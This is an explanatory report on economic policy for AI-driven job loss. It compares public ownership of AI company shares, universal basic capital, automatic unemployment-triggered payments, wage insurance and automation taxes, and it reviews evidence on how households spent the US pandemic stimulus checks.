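- **Paying out.** The fund could distribute its returns directly to citizens, whether or not they had any savings of their own.

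The paragraph doesn't specify the fund's size, the date of the first payment, how much of the returns to pay out or reinvest, or who would choose the investments or vote the shares. *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026), OpenAI's web page introducing the paper, calls the ideas "intentionally early and exploratory". The paper also suggests shifting taxes from payrolls toward capital and providing aid for displaced workers that would rise automatically with job losses.

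The Next Web's *OpenAI calls for robot taxes, a public wealth fund* (2026) compares the proposed fund to Alaska's Permanent Fund, which pays residents a yearly dividend from oil revenue. The comparison works well for the payout but poorly for how the fund would get its assets. Alaska owned oil-bearing land and could charge companies for the oil they extracted. The US government has no such claim on AI companies, so someone has to give the fund shares, either voluntarily or because Congress requires it.

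Proposals for putting company shares into public ownership were in circulation by the summer of 2026. OpenAI has reportedly offered to donate between 1 and 5 percent of its shares (Free Press Journal, *OpenAI Proposes Handing Over Up To 5% Stake To US Government*). Gardels describes an earlier proposal by Altman for a yearly tax of 2.5 percent of large companies' market value, payable in shares to a public fund. After ten years, the fund would own between 22 and 25 percent of each company, depending on whether the company issued new shares or took them from existing owners.

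Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill in June that would give the public a 50% stake in the biggest AI companies (Fortune, 2026). In the bill, the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (U.S. Senate), he argues that AI is a public resource because its value comes from books, songs, code and conversations that people have produced over generations.

*Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%* (Stan, 2026) gives a value for OpenAI that can be used to compare the public stakes. The table divides each stake among about 265 million American adults and assumes the fund pays out 4 percent of its value a year.

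| Public stake in OpenAI | Value of the stake | Value per adult | Yearly payment per adult |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 percent, donated | $42.5 billion | $160 | $6.40 |
| About 22 percent, after ten years of Altman's tax | $187 billion | $706 | $28 |
| 50 percent, as Sanders proposes | $425 billion | $1,604 | $64 |

Even a half stake in OpenAI would pay each adult little more than a dollar a week. The fund would need shares in many more companies, or those companies would have to become far more valuable, before anyone could live on the payments. *OpenAI wants to give us 5% of its success*, a blog post, argues that the 5 percent offer is either based on hype or nowhere near enough to cover the damage.

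A donated stake also looks less generous beside an ordinary tax. The federal government already takes 21 percent of corporate profits. If a company earns $100, it pays $21 in tax, and a public fund with 5 percent of the shares has a claim on 5 percent of the remaining $79, or about $4. Raising the tax rate from 21 to 25 percent would bring in about the same amount. The shares' advantage over the tax is that they can rise in value long before the company makes a profit.

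No version can start without legislation. According to the American Action Forum, a policy institute, a transfer of shares from OpenAI would at minimum require Congress to establish a sovereign wealth fund, a state-owned investment fund. The Trump administration has taken stakes in Intel and IBM, as Stan notes, but that did not create a payment to anyone. Income from the government's shares goes back to the government with no use specified in advance, according to a July analysis in Fortune (2026). If AI shares followed the same rules, none of the money would have to reach people who had lost their jobs.

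### Universal basic capital

Altman wants a form of what economists call universal basic capital, which gives every person a share of capital income instead of a fixed cash payment. Growiec and colleagues survey several designs, including one in which large firms give part of their stock to a public fund that issues equal "supershares" to everyone. They add that people must not be able to sell or accumulate these holdings, because otherwise the poor would sell to the rich and ownership would soon be as concentrated as before.

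That condition conflicts with the capital accounts that Anthropic recommends, which would let people withdraw money for retraining or to move house. Withdrawals would help Yang's middle manager, who needs cash this month more than a dividend for life, but a person who empties the account has no capital left when they lose their next job.

The payment from universal basic capital depends on three things:

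yearly payment = public share × capital's share of income × output per person

The public share is the part of all capital that citizens own in common. Capital's share of income is the part of national income that goes to the owners of machines, buildings and other capital, with the rest going to workers. If output per person doubles and both shares stay the same, the payment doubles without a new law. A fixed basic income stays the same until the government raises it or indexes it to some measure of the economy.

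Growiec and colleagues use a simple model of the economy to work out how income is split between workers and owners of capital as AI improves. With partial automation, AI can do some essential tasks alone, but others still need people. Workers move into those remaining tasks, where their labor is scarce and well paid, and capital's share of income settles below 100 percent. With full automation, machines can do every essential task, and capital's share approaches 100 percent as the share going to wages shrinks toward zero.

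The economists deliberately give no dollar figures, but Yang's figure of $84,000 for output per person allows a rough calculation. Suppose the public owns 20 percent of all capital. If capital's share of income is 40 percent under partial automation, each person receives 0.2 × 0.4 × $84,000, or $6,720 a year. Under full automation, capital's share rises to 100 percent and the annual payment rises to 0.2 × 1 × $84,000, or $16,800.

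The larger payment can still leave people worse off. Under partial automation, wages average $50,400 per person, so someone with average wages and no other investments has $57,120 including the payment. Under full automation, the same person has only the $16,800 payment. Output would have to be 3.4 times as large for that person to break even. If it were ten times as large, as Musk predicts, the payment would be $168,000 and almost everyone would be better off, though a person with no other capital would still have only a fifth of the average income. If the public owned all capital, everyone would receive the same amount.

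In the model, AI software's share of income may also rise sharply for a while, but it falls toward zero in the long run for the same reason that the token tax fades. A fund that held only shares in companies that sell AI models might therefore do well during the transition and badly afterwards, unless those companies also owned the data centers and robots. OpenAI's wording allows for a broader fund. If the fund began with a donation of OpenAI shares, its managers would need permission to sell some of them in order to diversify.

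### Ten years of a fixed payment and a share of profits

To compare the two kinds of income, suppose companies earn profits of $10,000 a year for every person in the country. One government promises each person a fixed $1,000 a year from taxes. Another owns a tenth of every company and pays out its share of the profits, which is also $1,000 per person at the start. In the fast-growth case, profits rise tenfold over ten years, as Musk forecasts for the whole economy. In the no-growth case, they stay the same. All amounts are in today's prices.

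| Payment to each person | Start | Year 5 | Year 10 | Total for years 1 to 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed payment, either case | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 | $10,000 |
| Share of profits, fast growth | $1,000 | $3,162 | $10,000 | about $43,800 |
| Share of profits, no growth | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 | $10,000 |

With fast growth, owners of the share receive more than four times as much over the decade as people who get the fixed payment. The fixed payment falls from 10 percent of profits to 1 percent, so the government could easily afford to raise it. A payment indexed to profits would match the share exactly. Growiec and colleagues suspect that the owners of capital would lobby against indexation, because they keep more whenever the payment lags behind profits. Under universal basic capital, they would have to take something away from people to get the same result, which is usually harder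 than blocking an increase.

Without growth, the two incomes are equal in this example only because it has no bad years. If profits halved in years four and five, the share would pay $500 in each of them and $9,000 over the decade. The fixed payment would still be $1,000 a year, but the government would have to borrow or raise taxes to cover it, so taxpayers would bear the loss instead of the recipients.

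Both incomes are far below Yang's $25,000. Paying that much would take two and a half times the country's total profits at the start, and a quarter of them after ten years of fast growth. Profits could therefore fund a large income near the end of the transition, in the world Musk expects, but not at the beginning, when the first office workers lose their jobs.

### The risk of relying on AI profits

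The biggest weakness of the ownership version is that it pays out late. Anthropic concedes that capital accounts compound slowly and "cannot alone compensate for permanent job loss that happens soon". At 7 percent a year, the $250 that Yang mentioned would grow to about $845 after 18 years. A fund that owned shares in fast-growing companies might receive no dividends in the early years, because such companies usually reinvest what they earn.

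The payments could also fail when people need them, because if the boom ended in a crash, people could lose their jobs and their dividends in the same year. Futurism objects that OpenAI's fund would "hitch the public's wellbeing to the boom-and-bust cycles of the tech industry". The British magazine Prospect suspects the state would be accepting shares in "wildly expensive businesses that are spending billions to collect millions".

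Supporters can answer that the shares work as insurance, an argument Growiec and colleagues attribute to the economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood. If AI disappoints, the shares pay little, but most people still have their wages. If AI replaces most workers, the shares become valuable just as wages disappear. The argument is persuasive for the long run, but the shares would not help in a crash, so the case for ownership is much stronger alongside a tax-funded payment than as a substitute for one. Anthropic takes the same view of its accounts and would pair them with income support.

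A government that pays dividends out of AI profits has a reason to regulate AI companies lightly, since a safety rule that delays a product also cuts the payment to voters. Weeks fears that private schemes would replace democratic citizenship with "corporate dependency". Blueprint for Free Speech's *How public good can trump private profit* cites the technology scholars Nathan Sanders and Bruce Schneier, who would rather have governments regulate AI as they do airlines and drug companies.

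An independent board can reduce the conflict. At Canada's public pension fund, the board, rather than politicians, appoints the managers and sets investment policy, according to the Hoover Institution. Norway's fund, worth roughly $2 trillion, is reputed to be the best-governed in the world, yet the country's parliament still argues about which companies the fund should own. Taxing AI profits to pay for a basic income would not avoid the problem either, because the government would lose revenue whenever it held the companies back, and there would be no board between politicians and the money.

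## Temporary aid for displaced workers: the case against planning for a universal income

Whether a country funds it through taxes or public shares, a universal income is worth its cost only if AI leaves a large part of the population permanently without work. Some economists and policy researchers doubt that this will happen, or at least not soon. They would treat a job lost to AI much like any other lost job. The government would pay people while they looked for work, help them find a new job, and then end the payments. If work did disappear later, Congress could create a universal income then.

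The argument assumes that most people who lose a job can find another one, so the place to start is the labor market.

### Jobs in late 2026

US unemployment was 4.0 percent in November 2026, which is low by historical standards, but employers cut 6,000 jobs that month, when analysts had expected them to add about 90,000 (Rainey, 2026, *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*). The unemployment rate fell anyway because people left the labor force, which counts everyone who has a job or is looking for one. The labor force had shrunk by a million people in a year. Hourly wages rose 3 percent over 12 months while prices rose 3.7 percent, so the average worker's pay bought less.

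Analysts drew opposite conclusions from the report. Carl Weinberg of High Frequency Economics thought the economy was at or very near full employment and had few people left to hire. Heather Long of Navy Federal Credit Union called the same figures "shockingly weak" and saw little hiring and little firing. AI is only one possible cause of the weak hiring, which CBS News' *U.S. labor market unexpectedly shed 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) connects to high interest rates and inflation. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) suggests that AI, if it is already having an effect, may be slowing hiring rather than raising unemployment.

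Slower hiring would hurt young people most, and there is some evidence that it does. The South Korean journalist 이 (2026) reports in *"신입사원·콜센터가 위험하다"···AI가 바꾼 선진국 고용 지형도* that the investment bank Goldman Sachs found in August that employment had grown more slowly since late 2022 in industries more exposed to AI, most visibly in call centers and entry-level jobs. Layoff figures would miss part of this effect because they don't count graduates who were never hired.

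Call centers are the clearest case of an occupation in decline. In *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, the workforce data firm Revelio Labs reported in October 2026 that worldwide call center employment was 5.3 percent below its December 2023 peak. Employment had fallen year over year in each of the latest eight quarters, the only such declines since 2009. In the middle-income countries that Revelio Labs studied, half of the workers who moved on took other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less pay.

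This decline is real but slow, at roughly 2 percent a year, and it is uneven. The Philippine outsourcing industry, which employed about 1.9 million people in 2025, is still growing, though The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026) identifies entry-level jobs as its weak point.

Amodei expects AI to displace workers faster and more broadly than earlier technologies did (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026, *The AI Layoff Trap*). In February 2026 Jack Dorsey, who runs the payments company Block, cut nearly half of its 10,000 staff and predicted that most companies would reach the same conclusion within a year. Nine months later, national unemployment data did not show layoffs on that scale. The forecasts could still come true, because employers may take years to reorganize around existing software, and the software keeps improving. But the data so far give little reason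 to build a permanent program around these forecasts.

Rogelberg (2026), in *Elon Musk says money ‘will stop being relevant’ in the future*, reports that economists are skeptical that automation will spread as widely and quickly as Musk expects. Rogelberg quotes Ioana Marinescu, an economist at the University of Pennsylvania, who points out that nobody yet knows who will win and who will lose from AI. She also worries that the winners will ask afterwards, "why do we have to pay for all these people's problems?"

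Marinescu does not oppose a basic income, which she has studied as a practical response to displacement. Her worry applies to any program that depends on the winners' money, though a smaller program needs less of it. It is also a reason to pass the taxes early, before the people who will owe them know that they will.

### Insuring the wage as well as the job

Unemployment insurance pays people part of their old wage for a limited time after they lose a job. Suppose a call center supervisor earns $60,000 a year and the benefit replaces half her pay for 26 weeks, a common limit in the United States. She receives $15,000. If Congress extended the limit to a year, she could receive $30,000. Brookings, the Washington research institute, lists proposals to make the benefit more generous for white-collar workers, who have higher incomes to replace.

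Wage insurance helps people who find work at lower pay. If the supervisor takes a new job at $45,000, she earns $15,000 a year less than before, and insurance that covers half the loss pays her $7,500 a year. Unemployment benefits stop when she starts work, but wage insurance begins then, so it gives her a reason to accept the job. It also suits many of the call center workers better than a longer unemployment benefit would.

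The policy framework that Anthropic published alongside Amodei's June essay matches these tools to the level of unemployment. At about 5 percent, it recommends wage insurance, training grants and looser occupational licensing rules. At 10 percent, it prioritizes larger unemployment benefits, with extra support for struggling industries and help with basic needs. The unemployment rate in November was below both levels.

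A payment described as a universal basic income (UBI) may not be universal. Jason Stockwood, the British investment minister, has spoken of "some sort of UBI" together with retraining for people whose industries disappear. A payment limited to those people would be targeted aid.

### Payments that start and stop automatically

An automatic trigger is a rule in law that starts or stops aid when a published statistic crosses a threshold. It lets a government settle the details before an emergency instead of writing a law during one.

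OpenAI wants a safety net of this kind for AI. Its summary, *20 Ideas for AI-Era Industrial Policy*, proposes first making sure that existing programs such as unemployment insurance and food assistance could cope with large numbers of people. Cash, training and wage insurance would then expand when disruption from AI passed "defined thresholds", which the summary doesn't specify. The extra aid would end when conditions stabilized, according to the technology news site The Decoder. The summary also refers to "AI-driven disruption", which implies that someone has to separate the jobs lost to AI from those lost to high interest rates, and the November jobs report shows how hard that would be.

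Politics is another obstacle. Axios' *OpenAI proposes new AI doom scenario* (2026) judges many of OpenAI's ideas politically implausible unless the disruption becomes severe enough to rearrange party coalitions. But a trigger is useful only if Congress enacts it before the disruption starts.

The economist Claudia Sahm, in *Direct Stimulus Payments to Individuals*, had worked out a much more precise trigger in 2019, when she was at the Federal Reserve. She designed it for recessions, and its rule needs only the national unemployment rate:

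start payments if U − U(low) ≥ 0.50 percentage points

Here U is the average unemployment rate over the latest three months, and U(low) is its lowest value in the previous 12 months. Averaging keeps one odd month from triggering payments. Since 1970, the rule would have started payments only during or soon after recessions, on average within three months of a recession's start.

The first year's payments would total 0.7 percent of GDP. Every adult would receive the same amount regardless of income, and parents would receive an additional half of the adult amount for each dependent child. In 2008 the total would have been $100 billion, or around $500 for a single adult. Based on Yang's figure of $84,000 for GDP per person, the total would now be about $200 billion, or roughly $660 per adult.

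A second payment would follow a year later only if unemployment had risen by at least 2 percentage points since the first. The yearly payments would shrink after unemployment peaked and stop once it was within 2 points of its starting level. If unemployment had risen from 5 percent to 10, for example, the payments would end when it fell to 7 percent.

Sahm's payment is universal but temporary, so it only partly fits either camp. She wanted to keep people spending in a recession and accepted that a yearly check could not replace a lost wage. Someone living on $3,000 a month, the sum Diamandis suggested, would spend a $660 check in about a week.

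### When people lose pay but unemployment stays low

A rule based on unemployment works only if people who lose their jobs look for new ones. Suppose a country has 120 million people in work and 5 million unemployed, an unemployment rate of 4.0 percent. Over a few months, AI eliminates 3 million jobs that each paid $60,000 a year. The table shows three possible outcomes.

| What the 3 million people do | Employed | Unemployed | Unemployment rate | Wages lost per year | Payments under Sahm's rule |
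|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look for work | 117 million | 8 million | 6.4 percent | $180 billion | Yes |
| Stop looking | 117 million | 5 million | 4.1 percent | $180 billion | No |
| Take new jobs at 30 percent less pay | 120 million | 5 million | 4.0 percent | $54 billion | No |

People who stop looking for work lose just as much as those who keep looking, but the unemployment figures exclude them, which keeps the payments from starting. Sahm anticipated the concern that people leaving the labor force could make the signal less clear, and replied that the rule had been remarkably reliable at the start of recessions. The low threshold also helps. If only a little over half a million of the 3 million kept looking, unemployment would still reach 4.5 percent and payments would start. The low threshold does not help people who move to worse jobs, because they still count as employed.

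A slow rise in unemployment could also fail to trigger the rule. If the rate rose by 0.4 points every year, the latest average would never be half a point above its 12-month low. After ten years, the rate would have doubled from 4 to 8 percent without triggering any payments.

The November figures suggest how large the problem could be. Money Tracker Daily's *Jobs Report* (2026) reports 6.9 million unemployed. The labor force also shrank by a million people over the year. If they had been looking for work instead, unemployment would have been about 4.6 percent rather than 4.0. Many of them may have retired or left the country, so this is not an estimate of displacement by AI.

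Anthropic calls high unemployment the strongest single signal, but would also have governments watch wages, underemployment, labor force participation and labor's share of national income. A trigger for payments could combine several of these. But participation also falls as a population ages, so a rule based on it could trigger payments because people were retiring. The share of 25-to-54-year-olds in work would be a better measure, combined with a measure of wages to include people who had taken a pay cut.

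### Why competing firms may automate too much

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas give a different reason to prefer aid for displaced workers. Workers are also customers. A firm that replaces a worker with AI keeps all of the savings, but most of the spending that the worker gives up would have gone to other firms. Each firm may therefore automate more than is good for all of them together. Their model of this uses the following quantities:

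- *N* is the number of competing firms.
- *w* is the wage for one task, *c* is the cost of having AI do it, and *s* = *w* − *c* is the saving.
- *λ* is the share of their income that workers spend on these firms' products.
- *η* is the share of lost wages that displaced workers get back through new jobs, benefits or other sources.
- *ℓ* = *λ*(1 − *η*)*w* is the spending that all the firms together lose for each automated task.
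- *k* measures how quickly automation gets harder. Each firm starts with its easiest tasks, and the extra cost of fitting AI to a task rises from zero for the easiest to *k* for the hardest.

A single firm bears only its own part of the lost spending, *ℓ*/*N*. It automates until the extra cost of the next task uses up what it gains:

share of tasks each firm automates = (*s* − *ℓ*/*N*) ÷ *k*

If the firms could decide together, they would count all of the lost spending:

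share that maximizes their joint profit = (*s* − *ℓ*) ÷ *k*

Suppose a task costs $100 in wages or $30 with AI, a saving of $70. Displaced workers get back 30 percent of their wages and spend half of any income on these firms' products. Each automated task then cuts workers' incomes by $70 and the firms' combined sales by $35, or $5 for each of seven firms. If *k* is $100, every firm automates 65 percent of its tasks, although their joint profit would be highest at 35 percent. Compared with no automation, profit rises by about $6 per task at 35 percent but by less than $2 at 65 percent. No firm has a reason to hold back alone, because it would give up its own savings and still lose sales from the other six firms' layoffs.

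The table applies three policies to the same example.

| Policy | Share each firm automates | Share that maximizes joint profit | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65 percent | 35 percent | 30 points |
| A fixed payment to everyone | 65 percent | 35 percent | 30 points |
| Aid that raises *η* from 30 to 80 percent | 69 percent | 60 percent | 9 points |
| A tax of $30 on each automated task | 35 percent | 35 percent | none |

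A universal payment raises a firm's sales by the same amount whether or not the firm replaces its workers, so it does not affect the decision to replace them. A tax on profits does not affect that decision either, because the number of automated tasks that earns the most before tax also earns the most after tax. Aid to displaced workers lets them keep buying, so each layoff does less damage to other firms.

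The aid narrows the gap without discouraging automation. In the example, firms automate slightly more than before because layoffs now reduce their sales by less. Reducing layoffs would require making employers pay for the aid, for instance through severance, so that they save less from each layoff.

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas favor the automation tax because it charges a firm for exactly the lost spending that falls on its rivals, *ℓ*(1 − 1/*N*), or $30 in this example. The revenue could pay for retraining or wage insurance. As more displaced workers recovered their incomes, *ℓ* would fall and so would the tax.

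### How far to trust the model

The result for universal payments depends on the payment staying the same however many jobs disappear. If a government raised the payment as wages fell, so that total spending held steady, a layoff would not reduce anyone's sales, and the gap would close. The model therefore supports aid that grows with displacement, whether it goes to displaced workers or to everyone. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas say that their result does not cover all designs of basic income.

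In the basic version, the owners spend none of their profits on the firms' products. If they spent half, the problem in the example would disappear. Half is a lot for a billionaire to spend on personal consumption, but companies also spend profits on buildings and equipment, and Rainey credits AI investment with helping manufacturers add 13,000 jobs in November.

The model also measures losses in money. Output stays the same however much the firms automate, and prices fall until customers buy all of it. Workers and owners have less money, but each dollar buys more. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas accept that their measure understates what consumers gain when AI also raises output. Falling prices are the harm in their model but the source of high income in Musk's account. Neither establishes how much of the lost income lower prices would offset.

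An automation tax would be awkward to collect. A tax office can use payroll and purchasing records to see when an existing company replaces its staff, but those records can't show replacement at a new company that never hired anyone. If only one country taxed automation, the work might also move abroad. Falling profits alongside mass layoffs would be evidence of the trap, but Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas concede that displacement has not reached the scale needed to test this.

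### What targeted aid misses

Supporters of universal payments reply that aid for displaced workers requires the government to decide who qualifies. If a call center closes because it lost a contract to a competitor that uses AI, its staff may be unable to prove that AI cost them their jobs. Will Raderman of the Searchlight Institute and Alex Mechanick of the Niskanen Center would avoid this problem by improving unemployment and re-employment programs for all workers, according to Searchlight's *Will OpenAI keep its promise to 'Keep People First?'*. This is clearly better than testing what caused each layoff, and the government would not have to define an AI job loss.

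Temporary aid for displaced workers would not help people who never had a job to lose. Marinescu notes that unemployment insurance requires evidence of previous work, which many young people don't have, although they may be among the most vulnerable to AI. Congress could drop that condition, as it did for many workers during the pandemic, but each extension brings the program closer to paying everyone. In *Direct Cash Payments in the Next Recession*, Hughes, Zewde and Hamilton (2023) consider unemployment insurance and food stamps too weak to counter a recession and propose automatic cash payments to fill the gap.

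Universal payments can be slow and incomplete too. For the 2008 payments, the tax agency estimated it needed 60 days to program its systems after Congress settled the details. Sahm reports that of 20 million people receiving Social Security or veterans' benefits, 17 percent were eligible but got nothing, largely because they had to file a tax return first. A government could fix both problems by preparing the payment lists in advance, and the same preparation would help unemployment offices.

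The greatest advantage of targeted aid is its lower cost. Under Sahm's formula, $200 billion would give every adult about $660. Divided among November's 6.9 million unemployed people, the same sum would give each about $29,000, more than the yearly income Yang proposes. But the advantage shrinks as displacement spreads. Paying the same amount to all 265 million adults would cost 38 times as much as paying only the people unemployed today. If half of all adults had lost their work, a universal payment would cost only twice as much as a targeted one, and the government would not have to check who qualified.

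## What the pandemic payments did for households

Musk and Diamandis treat the pandemic checks as a model for getting people through the transition. The US government sent money to most of the population three times within a year, and economists tracked how people used it. The payments showed that a government can get cash to most of a country within weeks. They are much weaker evidence that cash can replace a salary, which they were never meant to do.

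### Three rounds within a year

The table's dates and totals come from *Stimulus Checks*, a summary by GAO, the audit office of Congress. Its amounts and income limits come from the Congressional Research Service's *COVID-19 and Direct Payments* (2021).

| | Spring 2020 | Winter 2020–21 | Spring 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law passed | March 27 | December 27 | March 11 |
| First payments | April 10 | December 29 | March 17 |
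| Amount per adult | $1,200 | $600 | $1,400 |
| Amount per child | $500 | $600 | $1,400 |
| Income limit for the full amount, single person | $75,000 | $75,000 | $75,000 |
| Income at which a single person without children gets nothing | $99,000 | $87,000 | $80,000 |
| Number of payments | 168.2 million | 152.4 million | 175.8 million |
| Cost | $280 billion | $147.9 billion | $409.6 billion |

The payments totaled $837.5 billion, nearly eight times what the government paid out in the stimulus of 2008 and 2009. The Pandemic Response Accountability Committee, a federal oversight body, puts the total at $814 billion.

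The payment shrank gradually between the two income limits. In the first two rounds it fell by $5 for every $100 of income above $75,000, so a single person earning $85,000 received $700 in the first round and $100 in the second. For the third round, in 2021, Congress made the payment shrink faster, so the same person received nothing. The limits were twice as high for married couples.

In spring 2020, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency, based the payments on income from 2019 or 2018 tax returns. A single manager who earned $120,000 in 2019 and lost her job in March 2020 got no check that spring, though she could claim the money as a tax credit when she filed her 2020 return the following year. Musk expects office workers to lose their jobs first, and under the same rules many of them would be in her position. His proposal to send checks to everybody would avoid this problem,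 but it would also pay people who still earn well.

### Fast for most people, years late for others

The IRS began delivering money about two weeks after the first law passed, compared with about ten weeks in 2008, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Delivery of Economic Impact Payments (EIPs)* (2020). TIGTA, the inspector general that audits the agency, reported that the IRS issued 81.4 million payments worth $147.6 billion on April 10 alone. By early June it had made nearly 159 million payments, three quarters of them directly into bank accounts. Its workforce was a fifth smaller than in 2008, and its core computer systems were written in COBOL, a programming language it had used since the early 1960s.

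The agency became even faster with practice. In March 2021, it sent about 90 million payments, worth more than $242 billion, within a week of the law's passage, according to figures it announced on March 17 (IRS 2021).

This supports Musk's claim that government can send money quickly, but only after Congress has acted. Congress passed the first law two weeks after the president declared a national emergency, and took another nine months to pass the second. Someone who lost a job in April 2020 and never found another had to live on one check and whatever else was available from spring to the end of the year.

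The IRS had the most trouble reaching people whose incomes were too low to require a tax return. It could use other government records to pay those who received Social Security or veterans' benefits. An estimated 12 million others had to register, mostly online, when public libraries were closed and 46 percent of adults with household incomes below $30,000 had no computer. Some people who were sent prepaid debit cards mistook them for junk mail and threw them away.

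The inspector general's audit of the 2021 round, TIGTA's *American Rescue Plan Act* (2022), found that the IRS had calculated the right amount for 99.48 percent of the people it paid. That figure excludes people the IRS never paid. TIGTA found 644,705 apparently eligible people in the agency's own records who were still owed $1.6 billion. A year earlier it had identified perhaps 10 million who might have missed payments, and GAO noted that the IRS had no further plans to contact them. As late as December 2024, the IRS (2024) announced $2.4 billion in payments to a million people who had filed a 2021 return but left the line for the credit blank or entered zero.

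At first, the IRS also made many payments to people who should not have received them. By July 2020 it had made about 2.2 million payments, worth $3.5 billion, to people who had died. In the 2021 round, the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration found fewer than 10,000 such payments. In total, it found 1.2 million payments in that round to people who were probably ineligible, and the IRS generally had no authority to take the money back.

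Displaced office workers would be among the easiest people to pay, since they have recent tax returns and bank accounts. Young people who have never been hired would be harder to reach.

### How much people spent

Economists measured households' marginal propensity to consume in three quite different ways.

Olivier Coibion, Yuriy Gorodnichenko and Michael Weber asked people what they had done with their 2020 stimulus check. On average, respondents had spent about 40 percent of it, according to NBER's *Most Stimulus Payments Were Saved or Applied to Debt*, a digest of their paper. But households varied widely: about 40 percent of recipients spent nearly all of the money, 20 percent saved nearly all of it, and roughly another 20 percent used most of it to pay down debt.

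*Income, Liquidity, and the Consumption Response to the 2020 Economic Stimulus Payments* (Baker, Farrokhnia and colleagues, 2021) used daily bank transactions from SaverLife, a nonprofit whose users mostly have low or middle incomes, to compare each person's spending before and after the payment arrived. Because payments arrived on different days, the study could separate the effect of the money from changes that affected everyone on the same date, such as a new lockdown. People spent 14 cents of each dollar in the first week and between 25 and 30 cents within three months. Most of the extra spending came in the first month.

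Parker, Schild and colleagues (2022), in *Economic Impact Payments and Household Spending during the Pandemic*, used the Consumer Expenditure Survey, a government survey that asks a sample of the whole population about three months of spending at a time. Their method has three steps:

1. They use households that have not received a payment to estimate how spending would have changed without one.
2. They subtract that estimate from the actual change among recipients.
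3. They measure how much the remaining change rises with the size of the payment.

| Who measured it | Payment | Share spent | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coibion, Gorodnichenko and Weber | $1,200 | about 40 percent | up to the interview |
| Baker and colleagues | $1,200 | 25 to 30 percent | three months |
| Parker and colleagues | $1,200 | 23 percent | three months |
| Parker and colleagues | $600 | 25 percent | three months |
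| Parker and colleagues | $1,400 | about 2 percent | three months |

### Why the estimates differ

When people are asked what they did with a check, they may count purchases they would have made without it. Suppose a man with $3,000 in the bank uses his $1,200 check for groceries he would have bought anyway. He will truthfully tell an interviewer that he spent it all, but his bank records will show no extra spending, and his savings will be $1,200 higher than they would have been without the check. This is one reason to expect a higher spending figure from interviews than from bank records.

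The samples also differ. SaverLife's users are poorer than the average American, so they are likely to spend more of a windfall. Parker and colleagues cite two other analyses of bank and card data, also from mostly low-income groups, which estimate that people spent 46 and 66 percent of the first check within a few weeks. The studies also define spending differently. Baker and colleagues include mortgage and car loan payments, whereas Parker and colleagues include mortgage interest but not repayments of principal.

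After allowing for all this, both studies find that households spent roughly a quarter of the first check within three months. They disagree more about what people bought. Baker and colleagues found that spending rose mostly on food, other everyday goods, rent and overdue bills, and little on durable goods such as furniture and cars. Parker and colleagues found that everyday goods and services accounted for only 10 of the 23 percentage points, with some evidence that durables made up part of the rest. The difference in income between the samples may explain this, because people who are behind on rent tend to pay it before buying furniture.

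### Why so little of the $1,400 was spent at once

The 2 percent figure for the 2021 payment is almost certainly too low. Some recipients seem to have forgotten to report that payment in the survey, so the method wrongly counted them as having received nothing. When Parker and colleagues instead calculated who should have received a payment, the estimate rose but stayed fairly small.

There are good reasons to think the share of the money that households spent right away really fell. By spring 2021 many households had saved money because they could not travel or eat out, and they had already received two payments. The third was also the largest, and people tend to spend a smaller share of a larger windfall right away. In surveys that the Tax Foundation compiled, the share of households using the money to pay off debt rose from 14 percent for the first payment to 50 and 52 percent for the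 next two. That is consistent with a drop in spending, although more respondents in the later surveys were still waiting for their money.

Spending depended above all on how much money people already had. In the SaverLife data, people with less than $100 in their accounts spent more than half of the first check within three months, while people with more than $1,000 spent about 15 percent. Across the whole population, Parker and colleagues found that households with less than $2,000 in readily available savings spent at about two and a half times the rate of the middle third. Those with more than $12,500 hardly changed their spending. Workers who could not do their jobs from home also spent more of the first payment.

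Baker and colleagues surveyed SaverLife users and found that those who expected to lose their jobs or benefits saved considerably more of the check. People who fear losing their jobs to AI may well do the same. That would be sensible for each household, but it would weaken the argument that newly issued money could keep up demand as wages disappear. In the earlier example, the government replaced $50 of lost wages with $50 in checks, and households spent all of it. If they spent only a quarter within three months, the government would have to send $200 to add $50 of spending in that time.

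These percentages come from one-off payments, and people would probably spend more of an income they expected to continue. Shops were also partly closed in 2020. Parker and colleagues estimated that people spent about 45 percent of the first payment and 60 percent of the second over six months, though with wide margins of error. The money people still had after that became part of the dispute over inflation.

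If the payments are judged as insurance against lost wages, low average spending reflects poor targeting more than failure. By mid-2020 the government had sent about 145 million payments, while employment had fallen by 22 million, which is more than six payments for every lost job. If the government had divided the $271 billion that Parker and colleagues count for the first round among 22 million people, each would have received about $12,300. But it could quickly find those people only through the unemployment offices, which many of them were struggling to reach. Paying everyone was expensive, but it got money to some people whom other programs excluded.

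### Poverty fell sharply and then rose again

The official U.S. poverty rate counts cash income before tax, so it leaves out the stimulus payments, which were legally tax credits. The supplemental rate includes them because it adds tax credits, food assistance and housing subsidies. It also subtracts taxes and necessary expenses such as medical costs. The Census Bureau's *Expansions to Child Tax Credit Contributed to 46% Decline in Child Poverty* (2022) traces the split between the two rates for children to 2020, when the government created or expanded aid programs in response to the pandemic.

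| Supplemental poverty rate | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 9.2 percent | 7.8 percent | 12.4 percent |
| Children | 9.7 percent | 5.2 percent | 12.4 percent |

The figures for 2021 and the changes since 2020 come from the Census Bureau (2022), and the figures for 2022 come from the bureau's *Poverty in the United States*. The official poverty rate barely changed, from 11.6 percent in 2021 to 11.5 percent in 2022, so that rate alone does not show the effect of the payments.

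Much of the fall in child poverty in 2021 came from a second kind of cash payment. Congress enlarged the child tax credit, a tax reduction for parents, and had half of it paid in advance. From July to December, families received $250 to $300 a month for each child. GAO estimates that these payments cost $93.5 billion and benefited 84 percent of the country's children. They were more like a basic income for families than the stimulus checks were, because for half a year parents knew when the next payment would come.

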